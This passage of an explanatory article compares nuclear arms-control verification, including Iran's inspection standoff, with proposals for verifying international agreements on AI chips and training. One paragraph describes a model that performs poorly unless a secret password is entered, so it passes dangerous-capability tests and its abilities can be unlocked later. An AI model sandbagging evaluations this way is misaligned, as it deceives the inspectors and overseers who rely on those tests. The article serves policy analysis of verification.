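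A centrifuge plant, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, is far less conspicuous than the reactor. Making ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium (250 kilograms) in a year would take about 10,000 centrifuges of the kind the committee assumed, on a floor of roughly 10,000 square meters. They would use about 300 kilowatts of electricity, which is less than one eight-hundredth of the reactor's heat output and no more than many large commercial buildings use.

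Air sampling is also much better at detecting plutonium production than uranium enrichment. The committee cited a 1999 IAEA study of a network of 26 sampling stations in the Middle East, which concentrated on areas with enough roads, power lines and people to support a secret plant. The network would probably detect krypton-85, a gas that escapes when a plant extracts plutonium from used fuel, across 85 percent of these areas. It would probably detect a centrifuge plant, which might release a gram of enriched uranium a year or less, across only 2 percent. Sampling is much more effective inside a suspect building, where inspectors can pick up telltale particles by wiping a wall.

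Secret production also involves more people than secret storage. South Africa's weapons program employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime, and the committee thought even an experienced state would need several hundred. Any one of them could expose the program. The committee thought it "very unlikely" that a complete secret program would stay hidden over time if the state had made detailed declarations and had to admit inspectors to suspect sites. But a state that already had hidden material could skip the most visible steps and assemble weapons in almost any large building.

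### The intelligence record

The committee based this confidence partly on history. It wrote that in every case known by 2005, US intelligence had noticed a foreign weapons program well before the country had a weapon. American analysts had identified the main Soviet production sites by 1948, a year before the first Soviet test. They found China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before China's first test.

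US intelligence analysts were worse at judging dates and quantities. The Soviet test came sooner than most of them expected, and they thought the Lanzhou plant was still three years from operating. India's 1974 test surprised them, although they knew which facilities India could use.

Iraq is a doubtful success. The committee counted it as one because outsiders had noticed the program and it had not produced a weapon by the 1991 Gulf War. But after the war, inspectors found that the program was larger than anyone had believed, even though the IAEA had been visiting Iraq's declared sites for years. The record as a whole is also limited, since it cannot include a program that nobody has found.

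Two later cases were less reassuring. US officials learned of a reactor in Syria only when Israel told them, and Israel destroyed it in 2007. North Korea built an enrichment plant that the United States did not know about until the North Koreans showed it to a visiting Stanford professor, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*. The Syrian case is especially troubling because reactors were supposed to be easy to find. However, neither country had accepted the declarations and inspections that the committee assumed.

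The same article describes a 2014 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The board concluded after a three-year study that American abilities to find undeclared facilities and covert operations are "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist". It expected satellite pictures to be of limited use in future and wanted agencies to look for signs of weapons work in scientists' and engineers' communications. It also called for a national strategy to unite the many agencies involved, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defense Science Board*.

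The National Academies were more positive in their 2023 review and credited the United States with "significant capabilities" for monitoring and detection. But they wanted the government to make this work a higher priority and noted that the IAEA's resources had stayed the same for years while demands on it grew. The public version is a summary of a classified report, so outsiders cannot examine all the evidence behind these judgments.

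### Iran since June 2025

In Iran, inspectors have lost track of material they had already counted. When Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. The agency had verified all but 8 kilograms, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The uranium would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the "significant quantity" whose diversion the agency aims to detect within a month.

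Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. In September 2025 Iran agreed to procedures for new inspections, but it cancelled the agreement in November. It did let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged facilities at least once before the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that the agency saw regular vehicle traffic that month in satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to check the material, and Iran replied that normal inspections were untenable.

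Iran has also declared an enrichment plant that nobody from the agency has seen. Iran announced it on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because in February 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make them.

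The latest IAEA report, from November 13, 2026, did not change this position. Inspectors' most recent visit was to the Bushehr power plant in September, and Iran said it could not discuss further monitoring while under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A week later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In a statement the day before, Iran had argued that there was no guarantee its attackers would not use what inspectors learned to plan new strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program.

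CISAC expected that if a country refused to admit inspectors despite serious evidence against it, other countries would treat the refusal as an admission of guilt. But The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that Russia and China have joined Iran in arguing that the war made inspections too dangerous. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, rejected this argument, noting that his inspectors had kept working in Ukraine throughout the war there.

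## Applying the study's reasoning to agreements on AI chips and models

Two long reports from July 2025 describe how governments could verify AI agreements, and neither cites the 2005 study. Baker and colleagues based their framework on how the IAEA checks that a state's declaration is correct and complete, and on financial audits, which test a company's accounts in a similar way. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites a 2019 paper by Philippe, Glaser and Felten on cryptographic escrow for treaty declarations, a method close to CISAC's idea of sealed lists. The AI proposals share much of the committee's reasoning, but they seem to draw it from the wider practice of nuclear inspection.

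Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed agreements on nonproliferation, arms limits and nuclear tests. He found no known major failure in the strongest inspection system of each type. Weaker systems did fail, most notably the IAEA's earlier inspections, which concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker concluded that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification had been, but that researchers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips, and governments would have to start with a limited system they could expand. His findings concern how well inspectors detected violations and offer less guidance on what to do when a state stops cooperating, as Russia and Iran have done.

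### Checking declared computing

Under an AI agreement, a state would declare its large data centers and what it ran in them. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance without the others. Three use equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start on these three fairly soon, but the success of these methods would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. The equipment could provide firmer evidence, but a determined state could probably get around it until researchers solve a long list of technical problems.

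Developers could commit to their training records in the same way that CISAC wanted states to commit to lists of weapons. During training, a developer would regularly compute digests of its code, data and partly trained model, and hand over only those. Inspectors would later choose stretches of the training at random, and a data center that both sides trust would rerun them to check whether they lead to the declared model. The chance of catching a cheater would be calculated in the same way as for random checks of missiles. However, two runs of the same program on AI chips can give slightly different results, just as two radiation readings of the same warhead do. Inspectors would have to allow for some difference, and a cheating developer could try to exploit that allowance.

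Confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips, could serve as an information barrier. The developer supplies a secret model, the inspectors supply secret test questions, and the chip runs a program that both sides have approved. Each side sees only the final result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that this protection would probably not withstand every attack a state could mount. CISAC would guard against rigged equipment by letting inspectors take apart a randomly chosen copy. That is much harder with Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly would remove the need to trust the chip, but Baker and colleagues estimate that in early 2025 such proofs made running a model about 500,000 times slower.

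Even if inspectors test the right model, its owner could hide dangerous abilities from them. Harack and colleagues describe a model that performs poorly unless the user enters a secret password. Such a model could pass a test for dangerous abilities, and its owner could unlock them later. Inspectors might find the password by examining the training code, but developers regard that code as one of their most valuable secrets.

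To check that a data center has no undeclared work, inspectors could account for its chip-hours as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that the operator would have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. If inspectors can account for the work of a site's 20,000 chips to within 5 percent, the remaining 5 percent equals 1,000 chips running all the time. Several such sites could combine their unexplained capacity.

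Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made difficult assumptions, such as efficient training across many sites and military use of the same computers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that other experts' estimates for verification through hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

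*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 proposed mechanisms and found that those most useful for a treaty were the least developed. For example, nobody had built a working prototype of a secure meter inside a chip to count the chip's operations. The nuclear experience is a reason for caution about the five-year estimate. In 2005 CISAC thought its tools needed little further work, but 18 years later the National Academies still did not consider warhead confirmation mature.

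### Counting chips

Searching for secret data centers would be difficult, so Scher and Thiergart propose mainly tracking the chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow its sale and visit the data center where it ends up. This would play the same role as the audits of reactors and enrichment plants in CISAC's study. It could be more accurate than those audits, because a factory can number each chip, while some plutonium always ends up in pipes and waste.

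Factory records would help less with chips sold before tracking began. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compared 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions. She rated the feasibility of complete hardware lists for each data center as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand them. CISAC also doubted that states would soon exchange itemized lists of weapons.

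The committee's formula for hidden plutonium shows how much a count of chips could achieve. Suppose a country has one million AI chips and inspectors can estimate the total to within 5 percent, or 50,000 chips. These numbers are invented for illustration. The standard error is half the margin, or 25,000. If the state hides 10,000 chips, its chance of escaping the count is Φ(2 − 10,000/25,000), or about 94 percent. More accurate estimates would reduce this chance:

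| Accuracy of the inspectors' estimate | Chance that 10,000 hidden chips escape the count | Chips a state could hide with a 94% chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| ±5% | 94% | 10,000 |
| ±2% | 84% | 4,000 |
| ±1% | 50% | 2,000 |
| ±0.5% | 2% | 1,000 |

Baker and colleagues want to detect uses of thousands of chips over several months. Even a count accurate to 1 percent could miss a violation of that size. The formula assumes that errors are random, whereas smugglers deliberately remove chips from the records. If inspectors do not know how many chips have entered a country illegally, their estimate will be consistently too low, and the real chance of escaping detection will be higher than the table shows.

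An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 H100s would complete 10^24 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about nine and a half months.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much tighter limits. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. States would move their AI chips into monitored facilities, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together anywhere else. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A national count could not enforce this limit, because even the most accurate estimate in the table could miss more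 than 60 groups of that size. The draft therefore also relies on intelligence agencies, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections of suspect sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Electricity use would reveal a large hidden cluster more easily than a small one. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 would need about 7 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment. This is more than 20 times what CISAC's example of a secret centrifuge plant would use. But the cluster would give off about a twentieth as much heat as the plutonium reactor that the committee considered practically impossible to hide. Ansari notes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. He found no published study of how often such monitoring would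 raise false alarms.

A proposal from Uppsala University (2026) would combine power-grid data with records of chip exports and cloud use. Unusual patterns would automatically trigger a request for an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. Governments have been reluctant to make such accusations under existing treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand inspections of suspect sites, but according to Baker and colleagues, none has ever done so. An automatic request would avoid that problem, although a state could still refuse to admit the inspectors, as Iran has.

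Of CISAC's methods, "societal verification" applies most directly to AI agreements, in the form of whistleblower programs. More people could report a secret training project than a hidden warehouse of old weapons, because the project would need engineers and researchers, while a few caretakers could look after the warehouse.

Several imperfect checks together can be much stronger than any one of them. Harack and colleagues give the example of two independent checks that a cheater could evade with probabilities of 20 percent and 5 percent. The chance of evading both is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent. But the checks may not be independent in practice, because the same government could falsify the sales records, choose the staff and supply the electricity.

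### How chips and models differ from nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors can measure the radiation from a sealed container and learn something about its contents. Chips emit no such signal, and no measurement shows whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control has depended on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check against objective standards. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet produce evidence that experts generally accept.

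Chips also lose value faster than warheads. CISAC worried that a state could keep weapons hidden for decades, but a chip hidden for five years would be well behind the newest ones. Mistakes in counting old chips would therefore matter less each year, as long as inspectors kept track of new ones. Keeping track of them depends on chipmaking staying concentrated in a few places. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. He thinks production may be less concentrated by then.

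Accounting works for plutonium because material that goes into a hidden bomb must be missing from somewhere else. The essential part of a trained AI model is a computer file of numbers called weights. Copying the weights leaves the original in place and the number of chips unchanged, so accounting would not reveal the copy. Running one copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Inspectors would have to monitor training or make sure the weights never leave a secure data center. Scher and Thiergart consider the second approach promising for monitoring how developers use a finished model.

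Training can also be split across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centers with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. They suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to send text to users, but too slow for the constant exchange of data that training across groups requires.

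Better algorithms may be the hardest difference to deal with. The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability falls sharply from year to year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not, so a limit on computing becomes less effective over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose also restricting research that makes training more efficient. Such research may need only a few people and modest equipment, so inspectors would have to rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the restrictions.

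Outsiders also often do not know how much computing went into a leading model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues compared notable models but had confident estimates for only some of them, because too little data was public. If negotiators relied on estimates that were too high, they might set their limit too high and tell inspectors to look for larger clusters than a violator needs.

### Whether arms control suits AI

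Some critics think these differences make the whole approach a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, but AI is a general-purpose technology, so there is no separate weapon to count. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would hold American companies to the rules. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing the argument about counting.

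This objection is strong against rules on how people use AI. Harack and colleagues partly agree. They think that even after five years of work, governments could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent. The objection is weaker against limits on large-scale training, which still requires thousands of chips that inspectors can count. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and they have no equally simple test for an AI model.

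Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on controlling hardware, since they want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access. They admit that current controls leak. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Such leaks would make a treaty's count less accurate, but they also weaken export controls, and a treaty could at least give inspectors access to data centers inside China. Their doubts about China's motives are harder to answer, because inspections that show whether a government is keeping an agreement don't give it a reason to want one.

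### How much uncertainty to accept

Even governments that want an agreement would have to decide how much cheating they could risk missing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares this decision with the negotiations for a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a scientist's calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

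Daley expects the same dispute over AI, and thinks better monitoring could make it worse. Records that show whether a data center complies with the rules may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computers or which sites do military work. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves the other side with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement can then cite that doubt to demand more access. They can also treat any imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

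CISAC left the acceptable level of risk to governments too, but nuclear inspectors have an agreed unit, the significant quantity. AI negotiators have no equivalent. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would worry about 17 H100s in an unmonitored building, while Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands. Calculations can show what each choice would require, but not which is right. In the example of one million chips, an estimate accurate to 5 percent would almost certainly expose 100,000 hidden chips. To expose 10,000 with the same confidence, inspectors would need an estimate ten times as accurate or good evidence from other sources.

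To contain the dispute, Daley suggests that monitoring systems let the inspected state check what information they collected and kept. Daley also suggests that experts whom both sides trust test possible ways of cheating, under conditions agreed in advance, and publish how uncertain their results are. Governments could begin joint experiments before they negotiate, as an international group of scientists did for the nuclear test ban. That group worked for two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

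Governments would also have to agree on how quickly inspectors must detect a violation. The IAEA aims to detect within a month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a first weapon. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete about ten training runs of 10^24 operations each, the limit in the draft treaty. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they are too late to give any warning. He therefore wants chips to report on their use during training, and a fast procedure for challenging anything suspicious.
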